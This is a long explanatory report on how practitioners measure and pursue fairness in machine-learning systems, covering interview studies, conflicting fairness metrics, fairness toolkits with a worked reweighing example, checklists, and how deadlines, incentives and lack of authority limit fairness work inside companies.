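*Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2022 interviews with 11 engineers and researchers who built recommender systems at seven very large technology companies. Participants typically began a project with metrics from earlier projects, then wrote more than five new ones. About half had difficulty reusing colleagues' metrics because the old code lacked an explanation of its purpose.

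These practitioners faced conflicts between groups of users, and one said there was no "compelling" standard procedure for resolving them. But they also described fairness goals that did not conflict. One participant had to treat job seekers in one region equally while making sure that advertisers in several regions followed different local rules. A team with enough time could do both, but deciding which to do first was difficult. Yan and colleagues found that this was hard even when the law set requirements, and harder when it didn't. For example, racial discrimination is illegal in job recommendations but not in dating recommendations, so a team can't simply reuse its job metrics for a dating app.

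Yan and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which practitioners struggled to reconcile incompatible metrics, but the lack of a usable metric seems more common. Besides the survey figure, Boufaied and colleagues list unclear definitions of fairness and limited support for metrics among the obstacles people described in their 2025 study. A team that calculates none of these rates can't discover that they conflict. The dispute over fraud detection was not an example of the impossibility result. A stricter model catches more fraud but blocks more honest customers, and the two sides would have disagreed about that tradeoff even if every customer had belonged to the same group.

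This comparison is limited because most workshop participants and all participants in the recommender studies worked on language or recommendation products, where the standard criteria fit worst. Interviews with people who build credit or policing models might show the opposite pattern.

### Too many groups to compare

Whatever metric it uses, a team also has to choose which groups to compare, and the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of attributes. Suppose a team records sex in two categories, race in five, age in four and disability in two. Looking at one attribute at a time gives 13 groups and 18 pairs to compare. Combining all four attributes gives 2 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 80 groups and 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 pairs. Checking all four fairness criteria for each pair would take 12,640 comparisons.

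Teams can't safely ignore combinations of attributes such as race and gender, which researchers call intersections. A face-recognition model could be 95% accurate for men of race X and women of race Y, but only 75% accurate for women of race X and men of race Y. If the four groups are the same size, the model is 85% accurate for men, for women, for race X and for race Y. Testing by race or gender alone would show equal accuracy, although the model works much worse for half the users.

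Small groups make these comparisons unreliable. A test set of 10,000 people spread over 80 groups has 125 in each on average, and far fewer in the rare combinations. Under the common statistical standard, a perfectly fair model fails 5% of comparisons by chance, so a team comparing all 3,160 pairs of groups should expect about 158 false alarms. Comparing each group with the overall average would cut this to 80 comparisons and about four false alarms, but the largest groups would dominate that average.

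Choosing a measure is harder for recommender teams, which may have to compare many groups. One engineer told Yan and colleagues, "I cannot look through thousands of groups", and added that the data on most of them were too sparse. Another said that designers of metrics generally assume only a few groups. With 1,000 groups there are 499,500 pairs, too many to examine one by one.

Teams choose a few groups to evaluate. In the workshops reported by Madaio and colleagues, every team named more affected people than one evaluation could cover, and participants argued most about how to rank them. They wanted to start with the groups that would suffer most, but most teams had no regular way to ask those groups, so they guessed. Some proposed multiplying the severity of a harm by the number of people affected, which favours large groups. If a harm is five times as severe for a group of 1,000 as for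 a group of 10,000, the larger group still ranks first.

Three of the seven teams also considered starting with problems that were easy to fix. A member of the text-prediction team gave the example of British English, on which the team could improve performance quickly, though its speakers are unlikely to be among those the product serves worst. Others considered what might go viral or look bad in a headline, or which markets mattered most to the business. A product manager objected that a company could call itself "customer obsessed" and end up talking only to white men in corporate America.

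Some participants wanted the company to supply one list of attributes and groups that every team must consider, and to let each team set priorities within it. People could then at least see when a team had left something out. But a list that suits the United States may omit groups that face discrimination elsewhere, such as speakers of a minority language.

### What fairness costs in accuracy

Many teams also fear that a fairer model will perform worse, and sometimes it must. Suppose the lender in the first example had a perfect model and then had to refuse the same share of each group. If it refused 350 people from each, it would lend to 150 defaulters in A and refuse 150 reliable borrowers in B. Its accuracy would fall from 100% to 85%, and no other common refusal rate would do better. If the groups' default rates were 22% and 20%, the same rule would lower accuracy by one percentage point.

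Equalising error rates can reduce accuracy. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, moving group B's cut-off lowers accuracy in B from about 78% to 73%. The book also reports a general 2018 result by Corbett-Davies and Goel that a fairness constraint reduces accuracy only a little when the protected attribute adds little to what the other features predict, and a lot when it adds much.

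The effect of the gap in base rates on accuracy is clearest for a rule against using the attribute at all. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical credit records, and half come from each group. If 60% of one group and 20% of the other default, a model that knows each applicant's group can predict 700 outcomes correctly, while a model that doesn't can predict only 600. If the default rates are 42% and 38%, both models will predict that everybody repays, so the rule doesn't reduce accuracy. The accuracy lost to rules that equalise error rates also depends on the gap in base rates, as the lender's figures show.

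A team can also narrow the gap between groups with almost no loss of accuracy when it has several models of about the same quality to choose from. Of the two invented models compared earlier, the one with the smaller gap (8 points instead of 36) was only a fifth of a point less accurate overall.

Findings on recommender systems are also mixed. Yan and colleagues cite user studies in which people often preferred gender-biased recommendations to "debiased" ones, even when they knew about the bias, so correcting it may reduce user satisfaction somewhat. They also cite findings that a system can pursue several objectives at once without necessarily making any group of users worse off.

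The practitioners interviewed mostly feared losses in performance that they had not measured. One would not apply published techniques to a system already in use because of the "unknown risk", and said that a large drop in performance would be "a disaster". The worry is sensible for a product with a billion customers, but a team could often test a technique on a small share of users before deciding. Accuracy scores alone would not be enough to decide, because if the labels are prejudiced, a fairer model that no longer repeats the prejudice will appear to lose accuracy.

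Improving fairness can harm the user experience as well as accuracy. A developer told Holstein and colleagues that a change could improve a team's fairness numbers and still annoy users, who noticed that the product worked less well for their purpose. To limit this risk, several teams made small local fixes, such as blocking certain outputs. Some of these fixes caused new unfairness by censoring the groups they were meant to protect. In the survey, 71% of respondents said that tools to predict such side effects would be very or extremely useful.

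## How much do fairness toolkits and checklists help?

Researchers and companies have released free software packages, called fairness toolkits, that calculate many fairness metrics and include methods for shrinking the gaps they measure. AI Fairness 360, which IBM researchers released in 2018, and Fairlearn are two of the most widely studied. Other groups have written checklists of questions for teams to discuss as they build a product. Toolkits make the metrics easy to calculate, but practitioners still have to decide which ones matter, and they often struggle with that.

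### What a toolkit takes in and reports

*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes the first version of the toolkit of that name. The user loads a table with one row per person and identifies the columns that hold the features, the label and the protected attribute. The user also states which label is favourable, such as getting a loan, and which groups are "privileged", meaning historically better off. In an example about police searches in Connecticut, the paper treats Black and Hispanic people together as unprivileged, so a single figure for both could hide a difference between them.

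The toolkit can calculate 71 metrics. Some, such as the gap between groups in the share of favourable labels, need only the training data. Others, such as the gap in true-positive rates, compare a model's predictions with the true labels. The toolkit can also print a short description of each metric and the value it would have if there were no bias.

Bellamy and colleagues included many metrics in their toolkit because no single one suits every situation, but a long list is hard to use. An early design for the toolkit's web demonstration asked people to choose a dataset, one or two protected attributes and a metric, which even people familiar with AI found overwhelming. In the final version, users choose one of three datasets and see five metrics at once.

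The toolkit also offers nine remedies. Four change the training data, two change how the model learns, and three change the model's predictions afterwards. A team that has bought a model and can't retrain it can use only the last three.

### Reweighing, step by step

Reweighing is one of the remedies that change the training data. It leaves every example in place but makes some count more than others during training. The weight of an example is

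P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually has it. Suppose an employer hired 30 of 50 male applicants and 10 of 50 female applicants. Half the applicants are women and the employer hired 40% of applicants, so hired women would make up 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of the records if sex and hiring were unrelated. They actually make up 10%, so each of their records gets a weight of 2.

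| Examples | Number | Number if sex and hiring were unrelated | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Rejected men | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Hired women | 10 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Rejected women | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 30 |

With these weights, the hiring rate in the training data is 40% for both sexes. A mistake about a hired woman adds three times as much to the model's error as a mistake about a hired man, so treating being female as a reason for rejection does less to reduce that error.

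Suppose the model uses each applicant's sex and whether they have worked for five years without a break. The employer hired 28 of the 40 men who have, and 2 of the other 10 men. It hired 9 of the 20 women who have, and 1 of the other 30 women. The model recommends anyone whose estimated chance of being hired is above 50%. Without weights, the estimate is 70% for men with unbroken work and 45% for women with unbroken work, so the model recommends 40 men and no women. With weights, the estimates are 51% and 69%, so it recommends the same 40 men plus the 20 women with unbroken work.

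Reweighing has removed the penalty for being a woman, but the model still recommends 80% of the men and only 40% of the women. The remaining gap comes from the work record, which reweighing doesn't change. If the team had removed sex from the features, the model would have recommended the same 60 people with or without the weights.

Reweighing doesn't correct the labels either. A well-qualified woman whom a prejudiced manager rejected is still labeled a bad candidate, though with a weight of 0.75 instead of 1. Reweighing also doesn't add information. The ten hired women count as twenty, but the model still has only ten careers to learn from, and anything unusual about one of them counts double.

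Reweighing also assumes that the two groups should have the same rate, which makes sense if prejudice caused the difference. If the difference is real, reweighing trains the model on false rates. In the earlier lending example, half of group A and a fifth of group B would default. Reweighing would make the rate 35% in both, so a model that knew only the applicants' groups would underestimate the risk in A and overestimate it in B.

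Bellamy and colleagues tested the remedies on three public datasets, randomly splitting each into training and test data 25 times. On 45,222 census records, reweighing narrowed racial gaps in predicted income without much loss of accuracy. Another remedy, which changes borderline decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group, also narrowed the gaps considerably but made the model much less accurate. Two remedies meant to equalise error rates had little effect. Results were least certain on a German credit dataset with only 1,000 records, so a team with little data could easily mistake chance variation for improvement.

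### What practitioners do with toolkits

Practitioners have often found that fairness toolkits don't suit their work. In the talk *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee (2021) asked whether the toolkits were fit for commercial use. The talk was about a paper in which Lee and Jatinder Singh compared six toolkits and consulted practitioners through a focus group, interviews and a survey. *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Thirunahari's slides summarising the paper, lists compatibility problems, poor integration with other tools, and inadequate documentation and support among the flaws Lee and Singh found.

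The number of tools has grown since then. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) identified 50 fairness tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, some better maintained than others. Toolkits need maintenance to keep working with other software as it changes.

*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) reports on a survey of 56 people and on sessions in which 11 practitioners thought aloud while they worked with Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Participants copied example code, changed their problem to fit the tool, or dropped the sex column from the data. Dropping the column can leave much of the gap in place, as in the example of the invented employer.

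Changing the problem to fit the tool can also hide unfairness. Many of the toolkits' metrics need a label with two values, favourable and unfavourable. If a lender offers interest rates between 5% and 20% and its data scientist labels anything below 10% favourable, a group charged 11% will look as badly treated as a group charged 19%.

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, came closer to measuring what toolkits change. In 2022 they asked 30 practitioners to find out whether a hospital could use machine learning to predict which patients would return within 30 days. Twenty already knew Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. The other ten had no practical experience with fairness metrics, so after the hospital task they took a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a similar task for an insurance company.

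Before the tutorial, thinking about whether a model's results were fair did not come naturally to these ten participants. Afterwards they discussed unfairness in the results, compared metrics and considered remedies, although sometimes superficially. One said that seeing the toolkit work "made me realize that it's not only about the dataset".

The toolkit may not have caused all of the improvement. Balayn and colleagues had no comparison group that did both tasks without a tutorial, and by the second task the participants had already answered many questions about fairness and harm. One participant credited the discussion with the interviewers, more than the toolkit, for a change in perspective. A better test would give half the newcomers the same questions but no toolkit.

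Many participants also used the toolkits uncritically. They calculated every metric without asking what each one meant, or declared a model satisfactory once a few arbitrarily chosen metrics reached a certain value. Six of the 10 newcomers to fairness did this, as did four of the nine people with some experience and two of the 11 with a lot. Since fairness metrics often conflict, someone who calculates them all can find support for almost any conclusion.

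The difference between the newcomers and the most experienced group is suggestive, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. How people had learned about fairness seemed to matter too. All ten participants who had discussed it with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose metrics to suit the task, while half of those who had learned the metrics mainly from code looked at all of them without considering what they meant. People who seek out such discussions may already be more critical, so this doesn't prove that the discussions caused the difference.

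### Do toolkits narrow what people think about?

Critics say toolkits encourage people to reduce fairness to what software can calculate. A toolkit can show that a hospital's model misses more sick women than sick men, but not whether the hospital should use predictions to cut costs or whether patients agreed to the use of their records. One of Balayn's participants said that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox", and that blind use of toolkits would restrict people's view. More than half of the participants with experience of fairness raised similar concerns.

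In contrast, another participant thought the main benefit of toolkits was that the variety of options made people realise how difficult fairness is. Someone else could imagine running a quick check and finding a problem that nobody had considered.

Balayn and colleagues found that many people trusted the metrics too much, but found no evidence that toolkits made people think less, or more, about harms beyond a model's results. The newcomers had hardly thought about fairness before the tutorial, so the toolkit could do little to narrow their thinking. The danger seems greater for teams that would otherwise have asked broader questions, and for companies that treat a finished toolkit report as proof that a product is fair. Short interviews are a poor way to detect either problem.

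Even critical users may find that a toolkit doesn't cover their product. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people at one large South American software company in June and July 2024. They worked on four projects: translating sign language into Portuguese text, modelling for the energy industry, using language models in education, and recognising faces. The interviews lasted only 15 to 25 minutes.

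Participants mostly improvised their tests. They tested their models on images of people with different skin tones, generated synthetic examples of underrepresented groups and adjusted their models after user feedback. One team altered the shirts, positions and hands of people in its images. Several participants used standard metrics such as accuracy, although one warned that accuracy can mislead when data are unbalanced. Data scientists and programmers did most of this work, with little help from the company's professional testers.

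de Souza Santos and colleagues report that fairness definitions were hard for practitioners to interpret and apply, and they group the difficulties into five kinds: poor or unvaried data, lack of time, a lack of specialised tools and metrics, gaps in the team's knowledge, and models whose workings the testers couldn't see. The complaint about tools is surprising when dozens are available. Participants may not have known about them, or the tools may not have suited their products. The first version of AI Fairness 360 was built for tables of data, whereas three of the four projects involved images or language. Researchers have since published fairness tools for images, text and speech, but participants rarely used them.

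The interview questions didn't ask about toolkits by name, so some people may have used one without mentioning it. The researchers had a language model pick out relevant quotations, then checked a random fifth of them against the transcripts. This check would catch an invented quotation but not an important remark the model had missed. Balayn (2025), in *Harmful Impacts of ML*, likewise found no standard set of concerns or practices among developers.

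### Checklists

A checklist can cover things a toolkit can't calculate. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed a checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They began with 14 interviews and a draft based on existing checklists and research. In 27 workshops of 90 minutes each, participants then suggested changes and marked the items their teams would find easy or difficult. The researchers also showed some participants storyboards of teams using a checklist well or badly.

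The checklist covers six stages of a product's life, from the first idea to changes after launch. One item is to scrutinize the plan for harm to particular groups and weigh that harm against the expected benefits. Another is for the team to define its own fairness criteria. The checklist doesn't set any thresholds because participants worried that teams would find ways to meet a number "without making things more fair". They remembered people ticking off security checklists and believing that their products were then secure.

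Other participants welcomed the idea. One said that people want to do the right thing but "don't know what to ask". Many expected an official list to stop fairness problems from being overlooked, since their teams found them mostly by chance. They thought two items would be especially difficult: asking for the views of the people a product affects, and monitoring fairness after release. After launch, teams typically tracked speed, revenue and the number of users, but not fairness, even if they had checked for it beforehand.

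Other industries have had mixed results with checklists. After several airline crashes in the 1980s in which crews had misused checklists, researchers found that pilots skipped items they thought repeated other checks. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Some surgeons initially refused to use checklists, but once hospitals introduced them, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons were more likely to listen.

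Pilots' checklists mostly cover actions with known right answers, but fairness questions rarely have them. Madaio and colleagues therefore compared their fairness checklist with those used in structural engineering, which ensure that the people responsible have met and discussed the risks. They found little research on whether the engineering checklists work. They planned to try their own with teams later, so their 2020 study provides evidence about what practitioners wanted from a checklist, but not about whether using one makes a product fairer.

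Participants also said they would have to adapt any general checklist to their own products, as they had done with privacy and accessibility checklists. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues later studied how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist. They note that general-purpose resources can be too vague to use, and they treat adapting one as work in its own right. But a team that rewrites the list to suit its product can also remove the questions it would rather not answer.

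### Changing the product instead of the model

Some teams improve fairness without changing the model. The image-captioning team that replaced "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional" didn't need a fairness metric or more photos of female doctors. This worked because one accurate term covered both jobs, but it wouldn't work if users needed to know which job a person did. The model still associated men with doctors, and the same flaw could appear in other captions, such as ones that label female pilots as flight attendants.

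Holstein and colleagues also describe "fail-soft" design, in which developers expect a model to make mistakes and try to limit the harm they cause. A team that made tutoring software considered what would happen if it sent a personalised message to the wrong person. For example, a message saying "You seem to be struggling" could discourage a pupil who was doing well, whereas offering an optional extra exercise would do little harm.

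The lender in the earlier example could do something similar. Its model wrongly flags 100 reliable borrowers in group A (20%) and 40 in group B (5%). If the lender sends flagged applications to an underwriter who approves nine out of ten of the reliable ones, it will wrongly refuse 10 people in A and 4 in B. The gap in wrongful refusals falls from 15 percentage points to 1.5, but a toolkit that compares only the model's flags will show no improvement. Reliable borrowers in A are still four times as likely to be refused, and they have to wait for a review more often. The reviews could also be unfair if underwriters are biased, as the Earnest case suggests.

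In Holstein's survey, 40% of respondents said they had tried fail-soft strategies to address fairness problems. That can't be 40% of the whole sample, since only 21% said their teams had tried to fix such a problem at all. If it is 40% of that smaller group, it represents about 22 people.

Some teams preferred small local fixes because they feared the side effects of larger changes, but small fixes can also cause new problems. If a chatbot sometimes insults a religion, the quickest solution is to block every conversation that mentions that religion, but then its members can't ask the chatbot about their own holidays. One of Balayn's participants thought a company would be in trouble if it admitted changing some of its model's decisions to make them fairer, because the public might see the correction as a bias.

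A small fix may be enough for a one-off problem, but teams often can't tell whether a complaint is part of a wider pattern. A manager working on a translation product told Holstein and colleagues that persuading coworkers to solve a problem would be much easier with a hundred more examples of it. Of the survey respondents asked, 62% said a tool for finding other instances of a problem would be very or extremely useful.

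## How do deadlines, budgets and lines of authority limit fairness work?

A team can release an unfair product because it had no time to test for fairness, even if it knew which metric it needed and had free software to calculate it. Pant and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, six of whom had trouble reconciling fairness with technical constraints and blamed the complexity of AI and a lack of time. One engineer said his team talked about production first and bias afterwards, because "the working version is the most important". Another said that if a launch was delayed, unhappy stakeholders might find other people to do the job.

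Bias is harder to fix late in a project. By the time a model works, the team has decided what to predict, gathered the data and picked the features, so fixing a fault in any of these means redoing earlier work. Close to a deadline, the team may have time only to adjust the model's predictions, or may never look for bias. A data scientist said that he sometimes could not discover biases in the data when a project had a short timeline.

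A small budget can also leave nobody to check the work. An engineer in Japan said his company tried to have one person train a model and another evaluate it, because anyone can introduce bias into their own model, but that companies usually can't afford this. Only one other interviewee complained of having too few people. Many more had trouble obtaining data, partly because a team may have to decide whether a dataset is worth its price.

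### Organisations with little money

Most studies of practitioners have drawn on large technology companies and universities. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people who worked elsewhere, mainly at startups but also at non-technology companies and in a city government. The smallest companies had fewer than 15 employees. The interviews covered how people launched projects, evaluated models and thought about bias.

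Eleven of the 17 worried about releasing a biased model, but their methods for finding and reducing bias were mostly undeveloped. Part of the reason was the cost of training. One startup, whose data consisted mostly of videos of dogs, retrained its model on everything whenever it collected more data, and performance sometimes dropped unpredictably. A large company can train the same model several times and keep the best version, but only one of the organisations did this, and the startup couldn't afford to. It therefore added new kinds of data only when its users' needs forced it to. A company that took this approach with a product for people would be slow to improve it for the groups it served badly.

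Two interviewees described startup teams using accuracy figures to satisfy investors, which can lead a team to put off collecting more varied data.

Five interviewees relied on a person, such as the expert using the model, to override its mistakes. Hopkins and Booth found this troubling because earlier research shows that people tend to defer to a model even when they would do better alone. Passing responsibility to users costs a company little, which may be why it appeals to organisations that can't pay for more testing.

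People in these organisations generally had more say over decisions than staff at large companies, but they had fewer resources and less developed processes for assessing fairness, so they might have the authority to run a test but not the money for it.

### Learning about unfairness from complaints

Large companies can afford more testing, but many teams don't prioritise fairness. In the 2019 survey by Holstein and colleagues, 21% of respondents said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", and 36% said "not at all". People who cared about fairness were probably more likely to answer, so the true share of teams that gave it high priority may have been lower.

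Teams that don't look for unfairness learn about it from customers' complaints or press coverage. Interviewees often said their teams discovered serious problems this way, and an engineer working on image classification said that you find out "if someone raises hell online". Among respondents, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often found serious problems only after release, despite running user studies.

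User studies miss problems partly because they are small. A chatbot researcher said their team recruited 8 or 10 people at a time. If a group makes up 5% of users, about 60% of random samples of ten will include nobody from it. Most of the other samples will include only one member of the group, and the team may mistake that person's bad experience for a one-off.

Interviewees said their teams searched for security risks before anyone reported them, but typically looked for unfairness only after a specific complaint. Among respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% thought there might be some they had missed, and 55% thought there probably or definitely were.

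Complaints are also a biased source of information, because people can complain only about what they can see. Anyone can take a screenshot of an offensive image caption, but a borrower who is refused a loan doesn't know how the lender treated similar applicants from another group, so she can't tell whether the refusal was unfair. A company that waits for complaints will probably hear more about representational harms than about unequal decisions.

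*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people, 21 of them based in the US, at 19 organisations. Their jobs ranged from engineering and product management to law and human resources, and all were involved in "responsible AI", which covers fairness as well as other concerns such as accountability. Interviewees most commonly said their organisations acted only under outside pressure, above all from damaging media coverage. Some used this in meetings, asking what would happen if ProPublica, the news organisation that investigated COMPAS, found out about a product.

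Much of the fairness work was unpaid. Eleven of the 26 practitioners did it in addition to their official jobs, and some of these volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in models that were about to go into use.

### What companies reward

These habits can arise even when everyone cares about fairness. They can result from how companies set targets, as Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) show in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. The researchers interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former staff of responsible-AI projects at technology and consulting companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. They had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may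 have been unusually frustrated or unusually secure in their jobs, so it is hard to tell which way the sample is biased.

Companies direct product teams using a few metrics, such as revenue or monthly users. Promotions depend on improving these metrics and launching on time, and senior leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. An employee who delays a launch to investigate a possible bias therefore risks a poor review, even if colleagues agree the investigation is worthwhile. Most product staff Ali's interviewees dealt with were friendly and said they would like to help but had to launch the product.

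Fairness work rarely produces figures that can compete with business metrics such as engagement, because when it succeeds, a harm doesn't happen. An intern at a large technology company was asked to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a product alone than by slowing it down to make it safer. He saw no strong enough evidence during his time there. The company's data systems weren't built to produce it, so engagement remained the priority by default. Most of Rakova's interviewees also lacked metrics that captured the effect of their work, and some thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones.

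The people a product harms are mostly outside the company. One of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees, at a healthcare startup, considered the blind spots in its model "low risk" because a mistake would lead to a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. The startup doesn't pay the extra $240 or so.

An invented example shows how these pressures add up. Suppose a product will wrongly refuse 1,000 people, each of whom will lose $500, for a total of $500,000. A fairness test just before launch would reveal the fault in time to correct it, but it would take $60,000 of staff time and delay the launch, which would cost another $200,000. If the company skips the test, there is a 10% chance that someone will discover the fault and make the company compensate everyone, an expected cost of $50,000. Skipping the test therefore saves the company $210,000 on average, even though spending $260,000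 on the test and delay would prevent $500,000 of harm.

The manager who makes the decision has even less reason to test, because her bonus depends on this quarter's launch and the claims may arrive after she has moved to another team. Testing early enough to avoid the delay would cost $60,000, and would pay for itself if the chance of discovery were above 12% instead of 52%. Ali's interviewees also had better experiences when teams consulted them at the design stage, but teams often came to them after training a model.

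### Who can stop a launch?

Fairness staff at most of these companies could give advice but couldn't require anyone to follow it. The table shows what different people could do, according to the interviews by Ali and colleagues and a study of software engineers, *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023).

| Who | What they could do | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders | Set launch dates and decide whether reviews are compulsory | Ali and colleagues |
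| Product managers | Give or refuse time and money for fairness work | Ali and colleagues |
| Fairness and ethics staff | Advise, persuade and appeal to senior leaders | Ali and colleagues |
| Review committees, at a few companies | Approve or reject products that an assessment has marked as sensitive | Ali and colleagues |
| Engineers | Propose a fix, refuse a task or resign | Widder and colleagues |
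| Clients of consulting firms | Reject a consultant's objection | Widder and colleagues |

A former engineer and ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president was willing to back the ethics team if doing so would interfere with a launch. A director at a large technology company, who didn't work on ethics, said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team. He said such problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

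Other product staff may not know there is anyone to consult. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six people are too few to estimate how common this is, but product managers are the people who would have to act on such a team's advice.

Companies can ignore advice even when they have asked for it. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody put into practice. That figure would include an auditor with only one ignored recommendation, so it doesn't measure how often companies follow advice.

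A small minority of Ali's interviewees worked at companies with a stronger process. Teams there had to assess a product's possible effects at the start of development, and a committee had to approve any product the assessment classed as a "sensitive use". Interviewees mostly liked this arrangement. Many pointed out that privacy and security checks were already formal in a way that ethics checks were not. But staff don't always follow formal rules, and Earnest's staff allegedly never followed the company's rule on certifying new lending criteria.

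Some decisions come too early for fairness staff to influence. According to Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022), companies often apply their ethical principles while engineers are building a system, long after someone senior has agreed to build it for a particular client. The staff responsible for ethics often can't refuse the client.

Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a machine-learning conference, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed how an imaginary AI company could improve. Several groups wanted people at many levels to have a veto, from individual employees protected as whistleblowers to board members. They wanted nobody to be able to overrule a veto for other reasons, such as profit. The participants were volunteers with a strong interest in responsible AI, and they were designing an ideal company. If anyone could use a veto,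 one mistaken or malicious employee could block a useful product. A committee with a deadline for its decisions would reduce that risk.

### Getting things done without authority

Practitioners who can't give their colleagues orders have to persuade them. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied how they do this in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*. They recruited 23 practitioners from 17 companies, including data scientists, designers, product managers and engineers. Seventeen took part in interviews of about an hour, and 12, including six of the interviewees, joined workshops where people from different companies compared their experiences. All had worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles, so the study describes the practices of people motivated to do this work.

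Data scientists and engineers tended to judge a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers knew more about customers' concerns but often couldn't turn them into a test. Participants spent much of their effort closing this gap. One product manager had the whole team use some of its regular meetings to examine the model's false positives and false negatives and agree on what they meant for users. A data scientist in healthcare worked with user-experience researchers on a glossary that explained fairness metrics using real situations.

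Other practitioners attached fairness work to a process their company already required. One data scientist's company had repeatedly refused to adopt the team's fairness checklists, but it required every product team to answer ten privacy questions before a launch. The data scientist's team persuaded the privacy staff to add fairness questions to the form. The data scientist said the advantage was that "we don't have to persuade people to fill out this form". People from other teams then got in touch to work on fairness too.

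This arrangement gets around a lack of authority, but answering a question doesn't oblige a team to fix anything, and the data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last without more support from senior leaders. Privacy and fairness staff can also have conflicting interests. At several companies in the study by Andrus and colleagues, privacy teams had refused requests for the demographic data needed for fairness tests.

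Practitioners also used numbers because their colleagues preferred them. One product manager scored models from 1 to 10, with a lower score if a feature had no fairness analysis, and explained that engineers "just don't like low scores". Several participants who used numbers this way thought the numbers left out much of what matters about fairness. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, argues more broadly that relying on quantified evidence pushes aside what people know from their own experience of harm. Using scores to persuade engineers may also make it harder later to raise problems that can't be scored.

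People who do fairness work often get little credit for it. Most participants' companies did not count it in annual reviews. One engineer wrote teaching materials in her spare time, and they later became standard reading for new staff. Some colleagues thought one workshop would settle the matter. When a designer scheduled another, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already got the answer at the last one.

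Persuasion also depends on personal relationships, which reorganisations often disrupt. Ali's interviewees complained about how frequent these were, a common problem at companies that change direction quickly. The intern who had to show that slowing a product down would cost less than leaving it alone had three bosses in three months. He couldn't learn what his predecessors had tried, so he risked repeating it. A fairness specialist who has spent a year winning a product manager's trust may have to start again with a new one.

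### The personal cost of objecting

People who push harder can damage their own careers. One of Ali's interviewees had started the AI ethics work at his company and left because he expected to find problems just before a launch and have to tell more senior people to cancel it, with nothing in place to protect him. Several interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work because they had experienced discrimination themselves. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in December 2020. One of Deng's participants, a woman of colour, felt uncomfortable lecturing colleagues on why fairness should be a priority.

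Some of Rakova's interviewees described stress, and some had left their organisations within about a year of the interview. The study did not establish why they left, and people change jobs often in this industry, so the departures are weak evidence by themselves.

Widder and colleagues describe in more detail what happens when somebody objects. Between May and August 2022 they surveyed 115 software engineers who had had ethical concerns about their work, and interviewed 21 of them for about 40 minutes each. Most of the concerns were not about fairness. The most common involved military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance. Only one interviewee worked at a very large technology company at the time. The study is still useful here because the engineers' power to act probably doesn't depend much on which ethical problem they raise.

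One case concerned unequal access to a service. A client wanted software to round down the coordinates of properties when deciding whether they qualified for flood insurance. Rounding to two decimal places of a degree, for example, can shift a house by about a kilometre, which may put it on the wrong side of a boundary. The engineer suggested that the software answer "maybe" for properties near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

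Engineers generally had more success when the problem was small. Managers welcomed a report of a fault in construction crane simulation software because the company wanted its simulations to be correct. An engineer who objected to a product's whole purpose was in effect asking the company to give up the income from it. Fairness problems can be of either kind. The maker of a speech recogniser that fails on one accent has reason to fix it, but an employer may not want to change a hiring model that treats groups unequally if it selects the staff the employer wants.

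Money and immigration status also affected what people felt able to do. Several engineers said savings, or having nobody to support, had made it easier to act. Engineers on employer-sponsored visas may have to leave the country if they lose their job and don't find another quickly, which can discourage them from acting even if no manager threatens them.

### Has anything changed since these interviews?

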